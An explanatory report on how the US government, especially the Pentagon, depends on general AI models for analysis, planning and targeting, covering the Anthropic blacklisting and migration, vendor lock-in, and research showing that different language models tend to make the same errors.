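# Government dependence on AI systems for research, projection and surveillance, and the risks of concentrated state capability

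## What governments use general AI systems for

Ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies now use general AI models. One model may summarise reports, write software, search records and help to plan a military operation, whereas older government programs each did one job. These models spread quickly through the United States government in 2025 and 2026, especially its armed forces, and other states have bought similar systems, some from the same companies. This raises two worries that people often confuse. A government might become unable to work without a system that somebody else owns, and a handful of officials might use such systems to do what once required the cooperation of thousands of people.

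### One model, many offices

A face matcher and a budget model can both be excellent at their own jobs, but neither can do the other's. A face matcher compares two photographs and returns a score for how alike the faces are. A budget model is a set of equations that calculates expected revenue from a tax rate entered by an analyst.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition, reprinted in *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from Germany's network regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur), also mentions "self-supervision at scale", the usual way of making such models. The model learns by predicting missing pieces of an enormous body of text or images, without people labelling the examples first. A frontier model is a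 general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time.

The vendor, the company that develops a model and supplies it to a government, does the expensive training. An office then only has to give the model instructions in ordinary language and any documents the task requires, so a procurement office and a targeting cell can use the same model at the same time. This makes it easy to move models between offices, but the same faults can then affect each office's work. A general model that misreads dates may misread them in an intelligence summary, a supply plan and a benefits letter, whereas a faulty face-matching system can cause border officers to stop the wrong traveller but doesn't affect the revenue forecast.

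The contrast has limits, because many agencies can buy the same face matcher, and two offices that give a general model different instructions and documents will not get identical mistakes. Real systems also combine the two kinds of tool, including the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that find and label possible targets in satellite and drone video. Developers often train such models on specialised data for one task. Maven also has a language model that answers analysts' questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of the detections.

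Sources disagree about how much the general model adds. Defense One (2026), a defence news outlet, judged in March that Anthropic's Claude was an add-on to Maven, because the parts that fuse data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model. An anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book on the project, cited by CSIS, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both accounts can be true, since a late addition may still matter to users, but one unnamed official is weak evidence for the fivefold figure.

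### Three kinds of work

**Research and analysis** covers finding, summarising and interpreting information for officials. The Pentagon used a single-task tool for part of this work, the search engine GAMECHANGER, which held more than 50,000 defence policy documents. On 26 June 2026 its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) closed GAMECHANGER and moved the data into GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models (CDAO, 2026). Users had only a trial version of the new search that day, with the full version due later that summer. A general model can not only find documents but also write an answer from them and draft the memo that relies on it.

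**Projection** means forecasting events and simulating a policy's effects. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a force holds 1,200 interceptor missiles, fires 15 a day and receives 5 a day. The stock falls by 10 a day, leaving 300 after 90 days. If a new operation doubles the rate of fire to 30 a day, the stock falls by 25 a day and runs out on day 48.

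A spreadsheet can do that sum. It is harder to estimate the inputs, such as which deliveries will be late or how an adversary will respond to the operation. A general model can propose values for these from contracts, maintenance logs and intelligence reports, write the program that runs the simulation, and explain the result to a commander. The commander then sees mainly the figure of 48, although it depends on the judgements made in choosing the assumptions.

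**Standby surveillance and defence** relies on standby capabilities, which are powers of surveillance or force that are built and ready but not in general use, and that an order can turn on quickly. Maven's strike function nearly fits this definition. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user works on one screen to select a target that the software has detected, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Staff use the platform every day for intelligence and planning, but its capacity to strike at scale stays in reserve. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the system existed.

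Similarly, a city that records footage from every street camera but rarely reviews it uses only a small part of its surveillance capability. A model that can search the footage on request lets the city use the rest.

### How a model reaches an official

Governments obtain general AI systems most directly by contracting with the vendor. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the workflows would support.

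Most staff meet the models through a cloud service. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, while a dispute over usage limits kept Claude out. The three models have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. For classified networks the Pentagon made separate agreements in May 2026 with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Reflection, SpaceX (the owner of xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the cloud providers Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It announced them in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War; only Congress can change the legal name.)

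The last route is through an integrator, a contractor that builds a vendor's model into a larger system and sells that system to the government. Palantir is the integrator for Maven. When an analyst types a question, Palantir's software passes it to a language model and brings back the reply, so the analyst may never deal with the model's vendor. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Their opinion piece, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argues for rebuilding the government's own expertise.

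These routes give different parties control over which models the government uses. Under a direct contract, the government and the vendor negotiate terms. A portal lets the department offer several models and drop one. With an integrator, a third company has a say in which models are available. Outside firms are also common in civilian government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI projects for which agencies had disclosed an origin.

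### How much use there is

Official counts of GenAI.mil users call for some caution. About 80,000 people in the War Department used generative AI before the portal opened. Two months later the total had passed one million, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 2026 it was 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

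That is the number of people who have ever used the portal. Mazol said that about half a million people, or one in six, use generative AI "pretty much every day." Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026), but he was probably quoting the running total. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports an official's weekly figure that is higher than the all-time total Mazol gave that same week, so the two officials must have been counting different things. Half a million regular users is the safest figure to rely on, and it still means that daily use has grown at least sixfold in under a year. Maven is used for more consequential work but has fewer users, with more than 20,000 in May 2025 and, according to Harper, over 100,000 by September 2026.

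Spending has also risen steeply. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) found that agencies' commitments to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which is what agencies would pay if they took up every option, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of it. Agencies may never take up every option, so the $7.2 billion is a better guide to what they are doing now. Both totals include AI of every kind. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found AI contracts at only 28 of 441 federal agencies.

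Civilian agencies spend little by comparison, but they report many uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that the official inventory for 2025 lists 3,611, of which agencies had deployed or piloted about half. Many of these are still single-task tools. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, gives a rough idea of the balance. Generative AI made up about a quarter of the AI uses that eleven agencies reported in 2024, rising from 32 uses in 2023 to 282.

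### Other governments

Some of the same American suppliers also sell in Europe. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 without competing bids. The procurement took six months, one of the quickest in the alliance's history according to Rozouvan in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Nine member nations were already using the system. The defence publisher Janes reported that NATO had installed its version, which includes language models, at allied headquarters in the Netherlands and Belgium.

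The United Kingdom announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 on AI to support military decisions and targeting. The partnership identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, according to updategamers' *Project Maven*. That page is a copy of an encyclopedia article, which makes it a weak source for the figure. By comparison, the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and one companion system in its 2027 budget alone.

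The news site C4ISRNet wrote in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had reportedly used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own defence systems. A state can therefore gain part of its capability from a foreign vendor's models without a contract or the vendor's consent.

### Two meanings of concentration

People who warn that AI "concentrates" government may mean that the state depends on a single system, so that one fault, price rise or refusal affects everything at once. Or they may mean concentrated state capability, where a few officials can direct state powers that used to need the cooperation of many people. These American cases show that either can occur without the other.

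| | A few people direct great power | Power stays spread among many |
|---|---|---|
| **The state leans on one system** | Maven targeting: about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, on one integrator's platform (CSIS) | GenAI.mil until August 2026: over a million users, one vendor's model, largely office work (Vincent; Harper) |
| **The state uses several systems** | Classified networks: eight suppliers, all serving one department (War Department) | Civilian agencies: thousands of separate AI uses under 41 agencies (Brookings) |

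The Maven figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a twenty-person targeting cell in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders therefore needed the skill and willingness of fewer people. The twenty still took orders from those commanders, so the exercise did not make them powerful.

GenAI.mil is the opposite case. For almost nine months its users had only one vendor's model, so an outage would have interrupted all of them, but helping a clerk draft a travel form faster does not give the clerk power over anyone.

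The classified agreements are the hardest to categorize. They cover eight suppliers, but several of these mainly sell chips or cloud hosting, so the number of independent models is smaller. Even if there were eight independent models, the same leadership would control how they were used. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, addresses that control, including what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about how it uses the tools.

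Dependence on a vendor and concentration of power therefore need different remedies. A second vendor protects a ministry if the first one fails, but it doesn't limit what the minister can do. For example, adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil alongside Gemini made the Pentagon less reliant on Google without changing who was in charge. Requiring three officials to approve a search of citizens' records does limit the minister, though it doesn't help during an outage.

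## Dependence: when reliance becomes hard to undo

How well a government would cope without an AI system depends more on how long a replacement would take, and what would go wrong in the meantime, than on how much the system is used. An agency can use a tool all day and still be able to drop it in an afternoon, or use it only once a month but for something that nothing else can do.

### Use, reliance, dependence and lock-in

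An office uses a system when it does some of its work with the system but could stop tomorrow with little trouble. It relies on the system once it has planned its work around it, for instance by giving a team of five a workload that used to need eight. Reliance becomes dependence when the office cannot replace the system within the time the task allows without serious loss.

An office isn't dependent on an AI system for a particular task if the task can wait for the full replacement time, which is how long it takes to move the task to another system, or back to people, at the same quality. If the task can't wait that long, the answer depends on how much worse the work gets in the meantime. The figures in these examples are invented.

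| Task the model does | How long it can wait | Replacement time | Work in the meantime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting travel requests | A week | A day, since staff can type them | Slightly slower | Use |
| Searching a library of policy documents | Two days | Three months | Keyword search, which takes three times as long | Reliance |
| Screening live drone video | Ten minutes | Six months | Analysts watch a tenth of the footage | Dependence |

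A ministry therefore has to judge its dependence task by task, even if one model does all three.

A customer is locked in when leaving a vendor would cost more than it would save. Suppose an agency pays $4 million a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost $9 million for rebuilding software, testing it and retraining staff. Over a three-year contract, the vendor could raise its annual price from $4 million to just under $7 million before the agency would save anything by moving. The agency would be overpaying, but it may not be dependent on the model, because its work could wait until the switch was complete.

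Dependence can also occur without lock-in. If only one model can find a certain kind of software flaw, an agency that needs to find those flaws has no alternative to that model, even if switching would be easy.

### How reliance hardens

A low opening price makes it easy for agencies to start using an AI system. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buying office, announced deals under its OneGov programme that gave agencies access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that agencies would adopt the tools faster and more widely at that price, and could come to rely on the two companies even when something broke. Such a discount can be profitable for a vendor. In the example above, a vendor that charged $1 for the first year would give up $4 million and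 could recover as much as $9 million later.

Microsoft made a similar offer after a run of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, pledging the government $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, treats that episode as a warning about the AI discounts. But neither writer shows that a $1 deal has locked an agency in so far, and when two vendors charge the same nominal price, an agency can try both before it builds on either. A low price also can't explain the Pentagon's trouble with Claude, since that contract was worth up to $200 million. A discount is most dangerous to an agency that builds on one product before agreeing on its later price.

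Staff then fit their work to the product. They write instructions that get good answers from that model, connect it to their databases and build agents on it. A rival model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the office has to retest every workflow before trusting the results. A defence official quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) said the military had spent hundreds of hours training Claude. The official added that a command that had put more combat data through one model would get better results from it than from a competitor's. "Training" here could mean refining the instructions and examples around the model, in which case much of that work could move to a new vendor, or altering the model itself, in which case the command would have to start again.

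Some agencies may not know that they have Claude. Palantir built it into its platforms, Microsoft put it into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon offers it through Bedrock, a cloud service that supplies AI models. Goodwin and Salem (2026) note in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that all three products are common across the federal government. An agency can't plan to replace a component that it doesn't know about. This may matter less where a service already offers several models, since removing one could be as simple as picking another from a list.

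Goodwin and Salem see a deeper problem in software written by a model. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Code look like a human programmer's, and nobody can reliably identify them afterwards. Even developers who could vouch for their own code couldn't vouch for every outside component it uses. This is a good argument that no agency could fully remove Claude's work, but a weaker argument that the agency depends on Claude, because a finished program runs without the model that wrote it. The agency would have trouble if it had to change a program that no one on its staff understood, and even then a rival's model might be able to explain the code.

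Staff skill probably takes the longest to rebuild. If a team of 40 analysts loses 15% of its people each year and trains their replacements only with the model, about 18 of the original 40 remain after five years, and nobody else on the team has ever done the job by hand. Moving the work back to people then means recruiting new staff and teaching them before they can produce anything. Habitual use of AI also erodes skill. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wants them to learn a new skill, but the rule also gives them fewer chances to practise the old one.

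Goodwin and Salem describe this as a second wave of outsourcing. In the first, private workers replaced public ones, and now privately developed systems may replace both.

### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

The Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 gave it several models to choose from, but it had much less choice on its classified networks. Claude was the first frontier model there, and in February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still used only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model". He told Vincent and other reporters that this would have been a mistake with any vendor, because that vendor might have fallen behind.

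By then the Pentagon was using Claude in several ways, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times that drew on Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. Two people familiar with Maven said the platform used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers used Claude Code widely for their own programs and had created agents to sift large amounts of data. Other staff used Claude to query datasets, and parts of US Central Command used it in the war with Iran.

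In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced a six-month transition to another model. The transition continued during the litigation that followed. A federal judge struck down the designation in August but left the Pentagon free to change vendors, the trade site MeriTalk reported. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

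Forecasts of how hard it would be to replace Anthropic varied widely. A senior Pentagon official predicted "an enormous pain in the ass" in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Another official had conceded to Axios a day earlier that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Michael expected to finish within six months and pointed out that there were four frontier models to choose from. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting.

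The first weeks went badly for some users. An official told Reuters that staff did some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. They could do so partly because Claude was new, and most of them presumably remembered how they had worked before it. If they had used Claude for ten years, going back to Excel might have been harder.

Some people also moved slowly on purpose. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching fully to a rival and leaving themselves an easy way back. People who expect an order to be reversed have good reason to delay the expensive parts of obeying it, so replacement takes longer than the technology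 alone would require.

Michael said in June that about two thirds of the transition was complete. On 10 September he said it was about 90% complete, with the rest due by the end of the month, and that Maven and the other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The deadline seems to have slipped a little. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reported that the Pentagon had 180 days, which would have run out around the start of September, but MeriTalk later reported a removal date of 29 September.

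Michael's percentages are also hard to interpret, because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or computing work. A system counts as moved once it runs on another model, even if the results are worse, but replacement time, as defined above, lasts until quality returns to its previous level.

On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model that users can download and run themselves. Toh and Mullins wrote two weeks later that it was "far from clear" that the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology. But the two news reports they link to about the struggle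 to remove Claude date from March, before most of the migration.

The move was therefore probably complete or nearly complete by October, about seven months after Hegseth's order. Sankar is not neutral, since his company did much of the work and sells the platform, but his account fits the progress Michael had reported a month earlier.

Civilian agencies seem to have had an easier time. Within days of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, Defense One reported that many agencies had already done so. These agencies appear to have used Claude without relying on it, or to have relied on it only lightly, although an agency can stop quickly and still work more slowly as a result.

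### What users said of the substitutes

Reviews were mixed and changed over time. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael reported that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them." He was defending a policy he had helped carry out and passing on what others had told him.

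Still, both accounts may be accurate. The rivals released better models during those six months, so users in September were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with the Claude they remembered. A migration can therefore end with better tools than it started with, even if the first months are worse.

The sharpest complaint came from an official who pays for Claude privately. The official told Vincent that twenty minutes on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Most of that twelvefold difference probably has little to do with which company made the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, no access for other programs and no connection to an email inbox. GenAI.mil had also never offered Claude, so the official hadn't lost it there. The comparison is better evidence of how much the Pentagon's restrictions slow work than of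 what the Pentagon lost by leaving Anthropic.

### Who gains bargaining power

When a ministry quarrels with a supplier, each side's bargaining power depends on how well it could manage without the other. A ministry that could switch suppliers in a week can refuse terms it dislikes, but if switching would take seven months and the work can't wait, it has a strong reason to accept a higher price or limits on how it uses the system. By this argument, the longer a system would take to replace, the more power whoever controls it has.

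Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Pentagon leaders were shocked to realise how indispensable Claude had become and that they might lose access to it. Goodwin and Salem conclude that a single private company can now destabilise some of the government's most critical functions.

How fast a company could cut off a government customer depends on where the model runs. The judge in the August case found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. Anthropic could decline to renew a contract or withhold its newer models, but that would hurt the Pentagon over months. A vendor that serves a model from its own computers could cut off a customer the same day.

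The United States could also pressure Anthropic in ways an ordinary customer can't. According to MeriTalk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which was a much greater threat to the company than losing its Pentagon contract. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the ban "the equivalent of the death penalty" for Claude, because Amazon and Google host it and also work for the military.

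Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it kept the limits the Pentagon had rejected, and the Pentagon had to pay for a migration. Dependence made the break expensive, but it didn't allow Anthropic to dictate terms. A smaller state that relies on a foreign vendor would have a harder time, since it couldn't threaten the vendor's other business in the same way. The NATO members that use Maven, for instance, have no Defense Production Act to invoke against Palantir.

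Palantir's position may have improved. Sankar admitted that the company was "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and said it has since worked hard to let customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). That should make any one model quicker to replace, which weakens the model vendors, but it doesn't make Maven itself easier to replace. Sankar told CBS that being able to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so the feature that makes customers less dependent on Anthropic or OpenAI also gives them a reason to stay with Palantir.

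The Pentagon has changed Maven's main contractor once before, when the project was about a year old. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. Palantir owns the platform Maven now runs on, and a new integrator would have to reconnect well over a hundred data sources and retrain some 100,000 users. The War Department official who promised Vincent "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock" was talking about a choice of models, which would be much easier to arrange than a choice of platforms.

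### Does the quick replacement disprove the dependence?

A sceptic can argue that the Pentagon was locked in to its AI model and paid to replace it, but never depended on it. The Pentagon changed the model inside its most important AI platform within months, in the same year as a war. The whole migration took far less time than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had feared for recertification. Even the official who told Defense One that a quick and easy replacement was unrealistic said the move wouldn't affect Central Command's operations, because the command had many other AI tools.

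The usual reply is that conditions were unusually favourable. Rivals of roughly equal quality were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon also set its own deadline and kept Claude running while it moved. Reuters' sources said in March that the military was still using Claude after the blacklisting. The Pentagon would not have had six months' notice of a bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a sudden refusal.

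This reply is right about what the episode can prove. The episode gives a fairly good measure of replacement time, about seven months for everything and less for Maven. But a targeting cell can't wait anywhere near seven months, so whether it was dependent depends on how much worse its work would have been if it had lost Claude overnight. The episode didn't test that, because Claude stayed available. The Central Command official expected little harm, while the developers who stood to lose their agents expected a good deal, and both may be right about their own work.

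A government also cannot count on there always being an equal rival. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 federal agencies were asking for Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the White House's attempt to ban the company's products. The judge in the August case noted that the government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic for sensitive uses, months after labelling the company a risk. Michael's remark that the leading model changes every month, or maybe every week, is less reassuring to an agency that needs the leading model's abilities now than to one that can wait for a competitor to catch up.

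## Research and analysis: shared errors and misplaced trust

Being able to replace an AI model within a week doesn't help an agency that hasn't noticed the model is wrong. Mistakes in intelligence and policy analysis can stay hidden for years, because officials often never learn what a foreign government intended. When many offices repeat the same model's mistake, readers may take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

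### What analysts use the models for

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time that year. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in a speech on 9 April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no person took part in the writing. Defense One's longer account of the speech doesn't include that detail, and neither outlet said what the report was about or who checked it.

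Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that will be built into the agency's analysis software to draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgements are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy minister may read nothing else. Ellis said the tools wouldn't do the analysts' thinking for them. According to Semafor, he expects the tools to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within ten years.

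Intelligence agencies have good reasons to want such help. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another country's meetings, so they hand the watching and interpreting to a spy service. The service now hands some of the interpreting to a model, partly because it collects more than its staff can read. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* adds that buyouts and early retirements have left American agencies with fewer experienced analysts. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete if they don't change.

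In a June 2026 memo, President Trump pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Weeks later, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

Debora Pfaff, a professor at National Intelligence University, set out the main worry that same June in the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Earlier technology, such as better sensors, gave analysts more material, but people still did the reasoning. A generative model can propose hypotheses, pick out the important arguments and frame the question, so it may influence an assessment before the analyst has formed a view. Pfaff expects analysts to give confident, fluent text too much weight, especially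 when they are short of time. Junior analysts may learn less because they argue less with their mentors, and a whole agency may drift towards whichever interpretation is most common. She makes five recommendations:

1. Mark which parts of an assessment came from AI, and describe the prompts that produced them.
2. Protect human methods of challenge, such as dissents, devil's advocates and alternative analyses.
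3. Use several models together with human judgement, so that the tools don't push everyone to one answer.
4. Teach analysts to recognise a model's invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
5. Keep audit logs, and investigate whether AI contributed when an assessment turns out to be wrong.

Pfaff's article is an argument and reports no experiment. Other researchers have tested some of its assumptions, and their results suggest that using several models will help less than she hopes.

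### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose five analysts each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a neighbouring state is preparing to invade, and each is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. That figure adds up the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

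If the five work separately but all copy their answers from one model, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because all five give the same answer.

Correlated error is the tendency of judgements that share a source to be wrong on the same cases. Statisticians measure it with a correlation, r, which is 0 if a desk is no more likely to be wrong when another desk is, and 1 if all the desks are wrong whenever one is. Real offices would fall in between. If the five analysts took the model's answer on 60% of questions and worked alone on the rest, for example, r would be 0.6.

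| How the five analysts work | r | Majority is right | They are right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on every question | 0 | 94% | 99.9% |
| With the model on 60% of questions | 0.6 | 86% | 84% |
| With the model on every question | 1 | 80% | 80% |

The last column should worry a minister most. When five independent analysts all agree, they are wrong about one time in a thousand. If they rely on the model for 60% of questions, that rises to about one time in six, but their reports look the same to the minister.

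A formula from survey statistics converts a number of desks, n, into an effective number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r) comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but if every pair of estimates has a correlation of r, it divides the variance only by n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Ten desks with an r of 0.6 are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent opinions. Hiring more analysts hardly helps, since a hundred desks would be worth 1.66 and the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

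The formula accounts only for random error. If a model undercounts an enemy's missiles by 20%, an average of ten estimates made with it will also be about 20% too low.

The worry about shared algorithms is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who all use one algorithm to rank job applicants can make worse choices as a group than if each used its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them. The first employer hires the top applicant on the list and the second hires the next, so both rely on the same ranking and any mistakes in it. A fresh assessment by the second employer might have found someone the algorithm underrated.

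Theorists disagree about how much harm algorithmic monoculture does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one hiring market with such a monoculture and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But hiring may be unusual, because when every employer wrongly rejects an applicant, somebody else gets the job, which offsets part of the loss. There is no such offset when every intelligence desk wrongly dismisses a warning of an attack.

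### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

An agency might hope to get independent analyses by buying models from several companies. Ellis said the CIA wants to use more vendors, but his reason was that "the whims of a single company" shouldn't limit what the agency does.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

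Random picking is a weak baseline, because people and machines are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Part of the overlap in errors may therefore come from the questions. The cause hardly matters to an agency, since it can't catch one model's mistake by checking it against a second model that makes the same one.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking whether a report supports a claim. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas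 equally accurate independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on such questions, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people because Kohli drew the human answers at random from a large crowd and marked them against the same crowd's majority view. Ten analysts who trained together and read the same cables would probably share more errors than ten strangers.

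Average correlations between pairs of models can also hide questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose three models each miss two questions out of ten, and each pair has one miss in common. All three may have missed the same question, so that no way of choosing among their answers could get it right. Or each pair may have missed a different question, so that at least one model is right every time. The correlations are the same in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. On one set of 330 maths problems, all 67 models from 21 providers missed the same 17, more than twice as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems might have had faulty answer keys. Still, Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best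 single model unless there was a good way to tell which one to trust on each question.

Legal questions are closer to a government's own work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An agency that relied on a majority vote of all 15 would have rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of the questions.

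Choosing a checker from another company makes little difference. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired up 15 open-weight models and gave each pair false claims to judge. They read the verdicts from the models' internal signals as well as their written answers. By one method of reading those signals, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and by a second method it was slightly higher.

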